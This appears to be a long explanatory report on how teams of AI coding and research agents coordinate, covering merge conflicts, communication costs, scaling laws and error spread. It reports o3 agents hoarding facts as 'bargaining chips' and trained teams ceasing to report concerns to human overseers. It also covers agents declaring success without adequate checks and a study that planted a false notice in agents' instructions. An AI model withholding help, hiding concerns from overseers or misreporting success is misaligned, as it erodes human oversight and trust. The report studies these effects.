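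Mixing models helps less with open-ended research. For the materials papers, Bisht and colleagues estimated that ten hypotheses from a single model included the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ones, compared with 3.6 when each of ten models supplied one. For biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. These estimates rely on embeddings and probably understate the variety in both cases, but the gain from using ten models is still small. Choosing models from different companies may not matter much either. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* found no sign that models from the same company had more similar ideas than models from different ones, possibly because the companies' training data and methods have become so alike.

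## Conflicting edits to shared work

Even agents with different tasks can get in each other's way if they change the same code or data. A textual conflict occurs when two agents change the same lines differently. Suppose a training script sets the learning rate to 0.001, and two agents each edit their own copy:

```
learning_rate = 0.0005    # agent A's copy
learning_rate = 0.003     # agent B's copy
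```

To merge the copies, git compares each one with the version both agents started from. If only one agent changed a line, git keeps that change. If both changed it differently, git can't choose between the changes, so it reports a conflict that an agent or a person has to resolve.

A semantic conflict occurs when the edits merge cleanly but the combined program no longer works as intended. Here agent A changes a function to return a percentage, while agent B writes code in another file that expects a fraction:

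```
# scores.py, edited by agent A
def accuracy(correct, total):
    return 100 * correct / total    # previously: correct / total

# select.py, written by agent B
if accuracy(correct, total) > 0.9:
    keep(recipe)
```

Suppose agent A changes one file to report accuracy as a percentage, while agent B edits another to keep any recipe that scores above 0.9, meaning 90%. Each file works in its author's copy, but after the merge the program keeps any recipe that gets more than 0.9% of answers right. Git reports no conflict because the agents edited different files. A test that ran both files together could catch the mistake, but neither agent has a reason to write one because neither has seen the other's change.

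In research, such conflicts can be even harder to notice. Suppose agent A removes duplicate documents from the training data while agent B is testing a new learning-rate schedule. B's baseline used the old data, but its new run uses the cleaned data. If the cleaning raises the score by two points and the schedule lowers it by one, B will report that its schedule gained a point. Both runs finish without errors, and both scores are correct. To avoid the mistake, the team has to record which data each run used and rerun the baseline whenever the data changes, which uses some of the compute available for experiments.

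### Locking, merging and dividing the work

Locking a file prevents textual conflicts by letting only one agent change it at a time. The next agent starts from the finished edit, but it has to wait. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction f of its working time, the team can never do the work of more than 1/f agents. With f at 10%, ten agents could keep the lock in constant use, and an eleventh would add nothing. Locks that cover less reduce the waiting. In Carlini's compiler project, for example, each lock covered a single task. But a lock on one file doesn't protect code in other files that depend on it, so an edit to scores.py could still break select.py.

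Agents can instead work on separate copies and merge them afterwards. Nobody waits, but conflicts multiply as the team grows, because N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair conflicts with probability c, the expected number of conflicts is

c × N(N − 1)/2

If any two agents have a 1% chance of making conflicting edits in a round of work, ten agents will have a conflict about every second round. A hundred agents will have about 50 conflicts per round, and a thousand will have about 5,000, or five per agent. Merging small changes frequently would lower the chance of conflict between any two agents, as would a larger codebase in which they could spread out.

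A third option is to give each agent its own files and settle in advance how the parts will connect. This works well for formal proofs, where agents can write separate files and look up finished results in a shared database. It is harder when nobody knows beforehand which files a task will affect.

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, compared planning with warnings. One agent renamed an invoice field from "amount", in dollars, to "amountCents", in whole cents, while another wrote code to add up the invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged program was wrong in all 15 runs without coordination, and in all 15 when the second agent received a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. It was right in all 15 when a planning program described the exact change in advance and merged the first agent's work first. The plan was both earlier and more detailed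 than the warning, so either difference could explain the result. Muku also listed by hand the files each task would affect, which a real team would have to predict.

Dividing the work carefully can improve the result without saving time. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) had a manager agent identify which parts of a project depended on others and assign the parts to "engineer" agents. Each engineer had its own copy of the code and tested its changes before submitting them for merging.

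On PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce research papers, two engineer agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.3%, compared with 57.2% for a single agent, but took 15% longer and cost about twice as much. When the task was writing Python libraries, four engineer agents scored 59.1%, compared with 53.1% for a single agent, but took 2.3 times as long and cost more than four times as much. Two other models also scored higher with multiple engineer agents, but took longer and cost more.

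### Agents that watch a shared document

Merging can also happen continuously, as when several people type in the same online document. Pugachev (2025) tried this in *CodeCRDT* with agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The document used a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which gives every edit an identifier and orders simultaneous edits by a fixed rule. All copies therefore end up identical and no merge can fail, but two agents' edits may be mixed together.

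The agents coordinated through a shared document and sent each other no messages. One agent first wrote an outline of the program with a placeholder for each missing part. Up to five others then watched the document and filled in the placeholders. To claim one, an agent wrote its name beside it, waited 50 milliseconds and checked that the name was still there. If two agents claimed the same placeholder, only one name remained, and the agent whose name was gone looked for other work. The agents could also see finished parts and match their code to them.

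Pugachev ran 600 trials, in which agents built each of six small web applications 50 times in parallel and 50 times in sequence. Every document merged, but a check of 60 runs found semantic conflicts in roughly 5–10%, such as variables declared twice or mismatched data types. That is only three to six runs, so the rate is very uncertain. Pugachev also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These may be shares of the conflicts found, since they add up to 100% and can't be conflict rates if the overall rate is below 10%.

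| Application | In sequence | In parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45 s | 36 s | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56 s | 52 s | −7% | +10% |
| Markdown editor | 69 s | 64 s | −7% | −12% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56 s | 76 s | +36% | +82% |
| Dashboard | 64 s | 83 s | +29% | +98% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66 s | 93 s | +39% | +189% |

Parallel work was faster on the three applications with fairly independent parts and slower on the three whose parts relied on shared information, such as a timer that several parts of the screen have to display. However, Pugachev judged how closely the parts were connected only after reading the finished code.

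The slower teams also wrote much more code, and Pugachev attributes most of the slowdown to this, noting that parallel agents were faster per character on five of the six applications. But the slower teams still took longer to finish the same applications, and the extra code may itself result from agents solving shared problems separately. Some of the extra code may have been useful, since an AI evaluator rated the parallel programs 25% higher for performance, though 7.7% lower for code quality. Even on tic-tac-toe, parallel agents were only 1.27 times as fast.

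### Two agents with compatible features

Agents often fail to make their work compatible even when they can discuss it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents add different features to the same open-source library. For each set of tasks, the researchers had built a working version with all the features, so every pair of features was compatible. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. Afterwards the researchers merged the copies, used a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and ran the tests for both features.

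Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded on 183 tasks (28%), while a single agent given both features succeeded on 315 (48%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 168 and 307. Messages reduced textual conflicts but did not significantly change the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent ignored what its partner had clearly said it was doing. For example, one agent announced where it would add code, and the other carried on as if that code would not exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. One reported adding a check that was missing from the merged program, and its partner could not have known because the two were working on separate copies. In the other 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving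 a direct question unanswered.

*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), quotes an agent warning its partner that adding both of their data types to one copy would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add both.

Success fell further in larger teams. In a small test on 46 tasks, the success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had its own feature, some of the fall would come from having more features to get right. But if features failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would still be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. Conflicts probably explain the rest of the fall.

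In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Splitting the work therefore can't be the main reason the agents failed.

Newer models still have the problem. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two agents separate requests without telling either about the other. Some pairs of requests called for different changes to the same code, though a careful programmer could satisfy both. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 62% of these pairs, compared with 16% for two agents in parallel. Other pairs called for separate pieces of code that had to work together, and a single agent solved 86% of these, compared with 57% for two agents. In about half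 of the two-agent failures on this second kind of pair, the code merged cleanly but the agents had chosen different names, inputs or data formats.

When the second agent started from the first one's finished work, success rose to 54% and 77% with about the same number of tokens. But working in sequence loses the time that parallel work was meant to save. The second agent sometimes overwrote the first one's work, and it did so twice as often when it could see the history of edits. In the run records, the second agent seemed to mistake the first one's changes for failed attempts at its own task.

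Both groups of researchers chose tasks that were likely to conflict. When two requests called for different changes to the same code, Mediratta and colleagues excluded the pair if its separate reference solutions worked when merged. Both groups' failure rates are therefore probably much higher than a team would see on ordinary work, where many changes are unrelated.

### Hundreds of agents on one codebase

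Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, has tried several of these methods with much larger teams. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents that built a web browser from scratch. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Some kept the lock too long or crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did the work of two or three. The 1/f limit would give the same result if each agent needed the lock for a third to a half of its working time.

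The engineers then let agents read the file freely but rejected any change based on an outdated version. This reduced the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because none was responsible for the project as a whole.

Giving agents separate roles solved most of these problems. Planners study the code, create tasks, and can start more planners for parts of the project. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers, and then reports to the planner that requested the task.

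Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several problems the engineers encountered. In one version, a single agent did the planning, assigning, reviewing and merging, but it stopped launching new workers and declared the project finished too early. In another, an "integrator" agent had to approve every change, which held up hundreds of workers. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the team, because many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake and overwrote one another's work. The engineers removed the integrator and accepted a small, steady number of errors, which other agents soon fixed.

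The system ran for a week, and a Cursor engineer told Willison that about 2,000 agents were working at once at its peak. They wrote over a million lines of code, but Lin later called the browser a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. Cursor then redesigned the harness to deal with several recurring problems:

| Problem | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Split-brain design | Planners unaware of each other built the same thing in different ways | Planners make the design decisions and ensure that no two parts of the team decide the same question |
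| Disputes between planners | Planners kept reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and a separate agent reconciles contradictions |
| Merge conflicts | Workers overwrote the other change or abandoned their own | A neutral agent resolves the conflict |
| Oversized files | Many agents added code to the same few files, causing constant conflicts | The harness blocks changes to the file while an agent splits it up |
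| Reluctance to change core code | Agents left old designs in place even when they needed to change | Agents may break the old design on purpose if they leave a comment explaining why |

The last remedy depends on the compiler, which reports an error wherever code still relies on the old design. An agent that gets this error can read the comment and update its own part. In research, a change to a data-processing step often produces no error, so the team would need another way to find the affected experiments.

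Cursor compared the two harnesses by having agents rebuild SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new teams' databases passed 73–85% of a hidden test suite, while the old teams' passed 11–77%. With the model Grok 4.5, the old team had more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, including 7,771 in one file. The new team had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Much of this difference arose because the new team made fewer changes, since the old team saved changes about 70 times as often. The old team had roughly one conflict per change, and the new team probably had less than half as many per change.

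The new runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565, depending on the models. In the most expensive run, GPT-5.5 did all the work, and the workers alone cost $9,373. In the cheapest, Claude Opus 4.8 planned and a less expensive model, Composer 2.5, did the rest for $411. Lin reports similar quality from both, so a team may need its strongest model only for planning. Cheaper workers make each conflict less expensive to fix, but they may not make conflicts less common.

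Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It changed many parts of the harness at once, so its comparison can't show which remedies mattered most. It also graded its single-agent runs only informally, so the speed-up from using a team is unknown.

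## Lost information and the cost of communication

Agents would duplicate less work and make fewer conflicting edits if each knew what all the others were doing. But every message takes tokens to write and read, and fills part of the reader's context window, so too many messages leave an agent little room for its own work. If an agent receives too few, it works from stale or partial knowledge and can lose track of the whole project, as agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem did.

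Messages also leave things out. Suppose an agent finds that a lower learning rate helps, but only when the model trains on small batches of data. Its logs and reasoning fill 100,000 tokens, but it reports only that a lower learning rate helps. A second agent, which uses large batches, follows the advice and wastes a run. The first agent could have sent all 100,000 tokens, but if every agent on a team of ten did the same, each would have to read 900,000 tokens, more than four times the capacity of a 200,000-token context window.

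### Pairs and hierarchies

Brooks saw the same problem in human software teams. If each of n people must keep in touch with all the others, the number of links, like the number of conflicting edits, grows with the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Ten people form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 1,000 form 499,500. This is one reason for Brooks's law, and unlike the need to train newcomers, it also applies to copies of a model.

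A hierarchy needs far fewer links, because each agent reports to only one other. Suppose 1,000 workers report to 100 managers, who report to ten senior managers, who report to one lead agent. These 1,111 agents have 1,110 links, compared with about 617,000 if every agent were linked to every other. If every report is 1,000 tokens long, no agent has to read more than 10,000 tokens of reports at a time. But the workers wrote a million tokens, and the lead agent sees only 10,000 tokens of summaries of summaries. The condition about small batches would reach the lead agent only if the worker included it in its report and the manager and senior manager both kept it in their summaries.

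In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) measured how much time teams spend on coordination. They trained a model to work as a small company in which a CEO agent hires up to eight specialists. On long tasks, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. If every pair had needed as much time as the CEO and a single specialist did, a team of nine would have spent 96% of its time coordinating. In a strict hierarchy, the figure would have been about 21%.

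Attempts with very little or a great deal of coordination scored below average. Small teams did best when they spent 5–15% of their working time on coordination, and large teams did best at 15–20%, so the largest teams probably communicated too much.

The harness did not impose a hierarchy on these teams. As training went on, lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% of the CEOs' hires for software projects. The lead engineers received about five times as much text from their teammates as they passed to the CEO. CEOs with a lead engineer also looked at the other specialists' work 89% less often than CEOs without one, so they depended heavily on what the lead engineer told them.

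### The Universal Scalability Law

The Universal Scalability Law adds the cost of keeping everyone informed to Amdahl's law, so that extra agents can slow a team down:

S(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

According to the software blog Wide Awake Developers (2018), computer performance specialist Neil Gunther developed the law from measurements of many machines. Gunther's *How to Quantify Scalability*, published by Performance Dynamics, describes the first version, from 1993, as an extension of Amdahl's law.

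The number α is the share of the work that needs something only one agent can use at a time, such as a locked file. The number β is the time each agent spends exchanging information with each of the others, as a fraction of the time one agent would need for the whole job. If β is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with α as the share of the work that agents can't divide among themselves. In Web Performance Calendar, Gunther compares the delay from pairwise exchange to Brooks's law, using the example of extra cooks who delay a late meal further.

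Suppose a job would take one agent 1,000 hours, α is 0.02 and β is 0.0001. Then 20 hours of the work need the shared resource, and the team can divide the other 980. Each agent also spends six minutes coordinating with every other agent.

| Agents | Divided work | Shared resource | Exchange with colleagues | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 h | 20 h | 0 h | 1,000 h | 1 |
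| 10 | 98 h | 20 h | 0.9 h | 119 h | 8.4 |
| 99 | 9.9 h | 20 h | 9.8 h | 40 h | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 h | 20 h | 99.9 h | 121 h | 8.3 |

A team of 99 agents is the fastest, at about 25 times the speed of one agent. A team of 1,000 is only about eight times as fast as one agent, slightly slower than a team of ten, because each member spends 100 hours exchanging information for every hour of the divided work. In general, the fastest team has about √((1 − α)/β) members, so cutting β to a quarter of its value doubles the best team size.

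These values of α and β are illustrative, not measured from agents. β would be hard to measure with a small team, because exchange takes up less than 1% of the time with ten agents, compared with 83% with 1,000. The formula also assumes that every agent exchanges information with every other agent. In a hierarchy, the time each agent spends on messages could stay roughly constant as the team grows, and speed-up might never fall. But the formula doesn't account for the detail lost in summaries.

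### A surgical team of agents

Wu and colleagues also found a turning point in their web-development teams, at around eight agents, but in tokens per agent rather than time. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to that size, presumably because the fixed number of tokens needed for planning was spread over more agents. In larger teams, tokens per agent rose again, as one would expect if each new agent gives all the others more to read. However, Wu and colleagues counted all tokens together, so they can't separate the tokens used for messages from those used for code.

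They then tried the surgical team, a layout Brooks had recommended for people, in which specialists support one central figure. A coordinator agent divides the work, gives each specialist a role such as design or testing, and passes results between them. Specialists talk directly only when their parts depend on each other, so the number of links grows in proportion to the team's size rather than its square.

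On five web applications, the surgical team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system of agents with fixed roles. Although the surgical team called the model 10 times instead of 15, it used four times as many tokens and took 136 seconds instead of 24. The extra tokens may explain much of the better result.

The surgical team did about as well as Claude Code, the single-agent comparison. It completed 86% of the functions, compared with Claude Code's 82%, and used nearly the same number of tokens. It took 215 seconds on average, compared with 160 for Claude Code, but one application caused most of that delay. Without that application, the averages are 152 and 143 seconds. None of these comparisons varied the size of the surgical team, so it is still unknown whether the layout would let a team grow usefully beyond eight agents.

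### Facts divided among up to 100 agents

Some problems require an agent to collect a fact from every other member of the team. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) calculate in *s3* that if each transfer succeeds independently with probability q, an agent in a team of N gets all the facts with probability q^(N−1). If q is 99%, the chance is 97% in a team of four, 37% in a team of 100 and less than 1 in 20,000 in a team of 1,000. Agents can make transfers more reliable by repeating and checking messages, but that uses more tokens.

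In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well teams of 2 to 100 agents solve problems when each agent holds only part of the data. They split the data for 30 problems equally among the agents, who had up to 100 rounds to exchange messages or files. In the simplest problems, such as finding the largest number, one agent could collect a partial result from each of the others. Other problems, such as running totals, depended mainly on exchanges between neighbours. The hardest, such as sorting a long list, could require information from every agent. The table shows the share of agents that submitted the right answer when running on DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three open-weight models in the study.

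| Agents | Collecting partial results | Exchanges between neighbours | Exchanges among all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 62% | 36% |
| 5 | 72% | 55% | 17% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 10% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 6% |
| 50 | 38% | 17% | 0% |
| 100 | 41% | 14% | 0% |

Part of this decline comes from the amount of data rather than from teamwork, because each agent's share stayed the same size and a team of 100 therefore had 50 times as much data as a team of two. Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent running GPT-OSS-120B. On the simplest problems, its success rate fell from 97% with two agents' worth of data to 20% with a hundred agents' worth, while the teams' rate fell from 82% to 10%. On the hardest problems, with 50 agents' worth of data, the single agent was right 27% of the time and the team was never right. The size of the gap between the single agent and the teams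 is uncertain, because pairs of GPT-OSS agents average 62% in this comparison and 34% elsewhere in the paper.

Liu and colleagues' breakdown of failures only partly supports their conclusion that agents exchange facts well but reason from them badly. The most common fault, found in 37% of the runs they classified, was answering before hearing from enough other agents. One agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28. In 29% of runs, an agent had all the data but miscalculated, for instance submitting 619 instead of 620. In 30%, agents submitted different answers. Some runs had more than one of these faults. Missing facts were at least as common as faulty calculation, although an agent that stops asking too early has also misjudged what it needs to know.

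The researchers also point to answers that were nearly right. On the simplest problems, DeepSeek agents scored 88% when close answers counted and 62% when they did not. But a close answer doesn't prove that the agent had all the facts. For example, an agent can often get close to the right average with only part of the data.

Agents in the largest teams also communicated too little. Each DeepSeek agent sent an average of about 14 messages in teams of 20 and still only about 14 in teams of 100, counting each time it read its files as a message. Lack of room in the context window was rarely the reason, since these agents used an average of 7.5% of theirs. Some teams began sending most of their messages to one agent without being told to. This worked well for finding the largest number, but on the hardest problems teams with such a leader never succeeded, while those without one succeeded a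 third of the time. Liu and colleagues think the leader received more data than it could process.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether agents share information when sharing carries no penalty. Ten instances of a model held 100 facts between them, and each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four facts. The agents could see who held which fact, ask for it, and send copies of their own. Their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the total revenue from finished tasks.

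A simple program that requests every missing fact, answers every request and submits every finished task completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds with ten agents, and 400 with 20 agents. The table shows how much of this the models achieved.

| Model | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37% | 30% |
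| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 27% |
| o3 | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 7% |

Six of the eight models fell further short of the program when the team doubled from ten agents to 20, and DeepSeek-R1 completed slightly fewer tasks with the larger team. On a consistent measure, most of the losses are much smaller than the falls in efficiency that Yadav and colleagues report, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 99.8% to 73.2%. Their figure for ten agents is the share of ready tasks that the agents submitted, while their figure for 20 agents matches total output as a share of the maximum.

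To find out why some models did badly, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 agents reached 95% of the maximum, so they could ask for facts and use them. When the program made the requests and the agents answered them, they reached only 15%. In 39% of their private notes, o3 agents wrote about withholding facts or using them as leverage, and one called a fact "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 agents never wrote such things.

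The o3 agents had nothing to gain from bargaining, since an agent that sent a fact kept its own copy. But each agent earned revenue only from its own tasks, and a board showed everyone's revenue, which may have made the exercise look like a competition. A bonus for each fact sent, worth a tenth as much as a task, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. Explicit instructions on when to ask, send and submit raised o3's output from 34 to 63 and doubled GPT-5-mini's.

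Withholding can't explain every failure. o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17% of the maximum when the program made the requests, although its agents hardly ever wrote about bargaining. They may have had too many requests to deal with. Across the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, Yadav and colleagues found no significant correlation between general ability and output, so the study also doesn't show that more capable models generally cooperate less.

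### Training agents to work together

One objection to these results is that the models had never learned to work in teams. Epoch AI compares hand-written rules for teams to telling models to think step by step, which became unnecessary once companies trained models to reason. Models that haven't been trained for teamwork still work poorly in teams. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested 13 models in a survival game and found that the need to coordinate lowered their performance compared with a single-agent version.

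Jha and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train teams of four small models. Each agent held one number, and at least one agent had to submit the full list in order. When all four agents shared the reward for a correct list, 93% of the teams succeeded, compared with 13% when each agent was rewarded only for its own list. The individually rewarded agents learned to wait for the others' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent theirs. Unlike o3 in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, these agents withheld information because they had been trained with a reward that didn't depend on their teammates' results.

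With the shared reward, about 80% of teams settled on one broadcast per agent, close to the minimum the task allows. This pattern carried over to larger teams without further training. The trained teams performed much better than the alternatives with up to 12 agents but also struggled with 16, as one would expect if every transfer has some chance of failing.

In another task, agents searched a branching maze for its exit. Letting four agents send messages raised their success rate by 19 percentage points and cut the overlap between their searches by nearly half. Six communicating agents did about seven points better than six agents trained to search alone. Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones here, because an agent could find the exit without collecting a fact from every other agent.

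Zarov and colleagues trained a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, on a wider range of work. After training, a CEO with up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 points higher across all 16. Two models without this training did worse as teams than alone on 12 of the 16, although they may just have been unfamiliar with the harness. The trained teams gained most on work that they could divide, such as research reports. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, they scored 42% and the single agent scored 48%.

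Training for team success also changed what the agents told outsiders. In one test, agents could take control from a human committee and could report concerns to an independent inspector. None took control at any stage of training. A quarter of the way through, every team reported at least one concern, but from the halfway point at most 7% contacted either the inspector or the committee. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because reporting to people earned no reward.

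Researchers disagree about what to reward when training agents. Zarov and colleagues gave every agent the same credit for the team's result. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that also rewarding individual statements and requests raised a combined score by 21 to 25 points more than rewarding the final result alone. In *TeamGym* (2026), a model trained partly on financial questions in teams of two and three also improved in teams of four. However, answers sometimes improved without the agents sharing more of their private facts in the discussion.

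Most of these trained teams are small. The Chinese company Moonshot has larger systems: Kimi K2.5 can run up to 100 subagents and K2.6 up to 300, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). For K2.5, however, Moonshot trained only the lead agent and left the subagents unchanged. Both figures are limits on how many subagents the systems can start and don't measure how much faster the systems finish.

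Some teams benefit from communication even without special training. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, Park and colleagues found that five communicating agents solved about as many games as 33 separate agents would have. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, separate agents did better, because the teams had not yet made up for the effort of organising themselves. The puzzles clearly signalled when an agent had completed a level, so the others could tell which discoveries were worth copying. On command-line tasks, where the feedback was less reliable, two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones.

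## Errors that spread from agent to agent

Success is seldom as easy to recognize in research as it was in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, and a team that shares findings quickly will spread false ones as fast as true ones.

An isolated error wastes only the work of the agent that made it. If an agent misreads the log of one training run and drops a good idea, the team loses that run. A cascading error is one that other agents build on. Suppose an agent trains the baseline model on data that accidentally includes some of the test questions, so the baseline's score is too high. Forty agents then each spend six hours comparing a change with this baseline. The team loses 240 agent-hours and records some real improvements as failures.

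### The arithmetic of a long chain

Small error rates compound over a chain of steps, as failed transfers of facts do. If a result depends on 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Suppose a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, and the agent corrects those nine. Only 0.1% of steps still contain an error, so the chance of a chain with no errors rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

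| Dependent steps | No check | Check catches half of errors | Check catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 37% |

A second check of the same quality would raise the last figure from 37% to 90% if it missed different errors from the first, but it would add nothing if it missed the same ones.

Copies of one model violate this assumption of independence, since a checker tends to miss the same errors as the agent it checks. Correlation between errors at different steps is less harmful, because when errors cluster in a few difficult projects, more of the other projects are free of them.

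*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, shows how strongly one model's failures can be correlated across attempts at the same task. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75.2% of the general tasks on all three attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have failed all three attempts on fewer than one task in 1,000. It failed all three on 8.7% of the tasks.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

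Many later studies borrow their failure categories from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 200 run records from seven multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, which imitate software companies. Human annotators read more than 150 of them and, without using a fixed list of categories, noted what went wrong.

The researchers then tested whether three annotators would apply the resulting categories the same way. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on the first five records was only 0.24. After the annotators rewrote the definitions, it was 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the remaining records. Its agreement with the human labels was a kappa of 0.77.

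| Class | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.0%), not knowing when to stop (9.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%) |
| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%), missing or incomplete checks (6.8%), wrong checks (6.7%) |

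Cemri and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the organisation of the team, and tested this by changing the organisation but not the model. Clearer roles raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an extra check against the goals of the task raised it by 15.6. But ChatDev started at 33%, so many failures remained. The failure classes also don't separate problems caused by the team's organisation from those caused by the model. For example, an agent may repeat a step because the harness gives it a fixed number of turns, or because the model has lost track of what it has done.

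A study of later models suggests that the model matters more than the class names imply. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, applied the same categories to 310 attempts to diagnose faults in computer systems. With the same harness, failed runs by GPT-OSS-120B had an average of 5.3 different kinds of failure, compared with 2.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-OSS lost its conversation history in 24% of runs and Gemini never did, although Cemri and colleagues classify this as a system design fault. GPT-OSS's small early mistakes tended to grow into larger ones, while Gemini usually failed at one point, most often by declaring success without checking properly.

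The overall failure rates that Cemri and colleagues reported, from 41% to 87% depending on the system, are now out of date. They came from systems running GPT-4o and Claude 3, and ChatDev's failures included noughts and crosses programs that announced the wrong winner. Within a year, Carlini's 16 agents had written a C compiler. Faulty checking is the least outdated part of Cemri and colleagues' classification.

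### How a false statement travels

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked how one false statement spread through six multi-agent systems. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, the notice spread one agent at a time. When all agents could read each other's messages, it reached nearly all of them within three steps. Every agent eventually adopted it in five of the six systems, including some with a reviewer.

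In teams with a lead agent, how far a false notice spread depended mostly on where it started. A notice that started with the lead agent reached the whole team. One that started with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one system and 15.9% in the other, because it could spread only if the lead agent accepted it. Kim and colleagues also found that errors were amplified less with central checking (4.4 times) than without it (17.2 times).

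Xie and colleagues model the spread like an infection. If k colleagues hold the false claim and each persuades an agent with probability β in a given round, the agent adopts the claim with probability

1 − (1 − β)^k

In teams where everyone reads everything, the estimated chance that one colleague persuades an agent of a claim (β) was 0.37. At that rate, five colleagues persuade the agent 90% of the time, even if all five got the claim from the same place. Once an agent was persuaded, the estimated chance that it would drop the claim was at most 2.5% per round.

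These figures probably exaggerate how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because models learn to trust their instructions. When the researchers put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it usually reached the final result in fewer than one in eight runs.

Testing agents one at a time can help predict how far an error will spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined these measurements along the paths through which agents passed their work. They did this for six ways of organising a team. Their predictions of how strongly errors would affect the team's final output had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent the method identified raised accuracy by an average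 of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens.

Current models vary widely in how well they catch another agent's mistake. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a main agent that had to collect facts from other agents to make a decision. One of the other agents first answered a slightly different question, for example by giving the result of an April security clearance instead of the March one. With this error, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 90.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 98.7% to 45.8%. In more than half of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol never asked for a correction. Claude Opus 5 took longer to reach its answers, needing an average of 4.0 rounds of questions instead of 2.2.

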